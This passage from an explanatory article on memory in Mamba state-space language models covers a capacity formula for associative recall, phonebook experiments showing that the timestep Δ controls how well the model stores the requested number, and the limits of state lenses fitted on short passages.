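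probability of success ≈ Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 log V) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, F is the number of pairs, V is the vocabulary size, and N and D are the state and embedding dimensions. With 16 pairs and 1,024 words, the formula gives about 19% when N and D are both 16, 81% when both are 32, and almost 100% when both are 64. Trained versions of the simplified model followed the predicted curve closely.

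They also found that the simplified model failed completely without Mamba's short convolution, the step that mixes each token with the few before it. A key and its value are separate tokens, so the model has to combine them before it can store them as a pair.

The evidence for ordinary Mamba models is weaker. A full single-layer Mamba trained on the task also fitted the curve, but only after Koren and colleagues adjusted a constant. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, recall became less accurate as the number of facts increased, and the model with the largest state retained the most. Those trends agree with the theory, but many other forms of limited memory would produce them too.

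### When the right information arrives too late

Storage space does not seem to be the only problem. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) told two Mamba-2 models whose telephone number they would need, then gave them a phonebook. The models could have ignored every other entry, but their accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew longer.

Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on long phonebooks. Yarden and colleagues then compared how the models processed the marked and unmarked entries.

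They trained probes on the recurrent state at later entries, using a version of the task with 20 professions instead of telephone numbers. The probes identified the right profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the entry had been marked. The models' difficulty therefore began when they stored the information, before they had to retrieve it.

Mamba's timestep Δ controls how much the state decays and how much of the current token enters it, with higher values storing more. Yarden and colleagues recorded Δ at the ten digits of the marked number and copied these values into the run with the unmarked number. Accuracy rose almost to the level for marked entries. Copying the values from the unmarked run into the marked one lowered accuracy to the level for unmarked entries. Multiplying Δ at the right digits could make recall nearly perfect, and reducing it could make the model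 fail almost every time.

The model could therefore store the number but did not set Δ correctly. Each layer computes Δ from the current token's vector, so that vector must already indicate that the entry is the requested one. Probes could detect this after one or two layers for marked entries, but for unmarked entries their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. The information became visible in Δ several layers later. By then, the model had passed some of the early and middle layers where correcting Δ improved recall.

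These experiments do not rule out limited capacity as a further cause, because a larger Δ also makes the right number stand out from the others in a crowded state. But the copying experiment shows that better control of the writes can overcome much of the problem without a larger state.

### Longer texts

The phonebooks had 150 entries for one model and 400 for the other. At a minimum of about 14 tokens per entry, they were more than 2,000 and 5,500 tokens long, much longer than the 128-token passages used for Wang and Reid's lenses. Even an 80-word list, counting its commas, is longer than those passages.

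A lens fitted on short passages may still work on longer ones, because the relation between a state and the words it makes more likely need not change with length. But the fitting never includes an effect more than 110 tokens away. The lens could therefore give too little weight to entries of the state that matter only much later, and might miss information that a model keeps for a long time.

Other research on long texts has looked for the parts of the model responsible for memory loss. According to Yarden and colleagues, one team attributes Mamba's decline on long texts to a limited range set by the length of its training texts, and another traces it to the channels that carry information over long distances. These findings help explain why information disappears, but phonebook tests and decay rates reveal little about what the state contains after several pages of ordinary prose. One could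 fit the state lens on passages of several thousand tokens and check whether the subject of the first page can still be decoded after the text has moved on. Editing that subject in the state would then show whether it still affects what the model writes.
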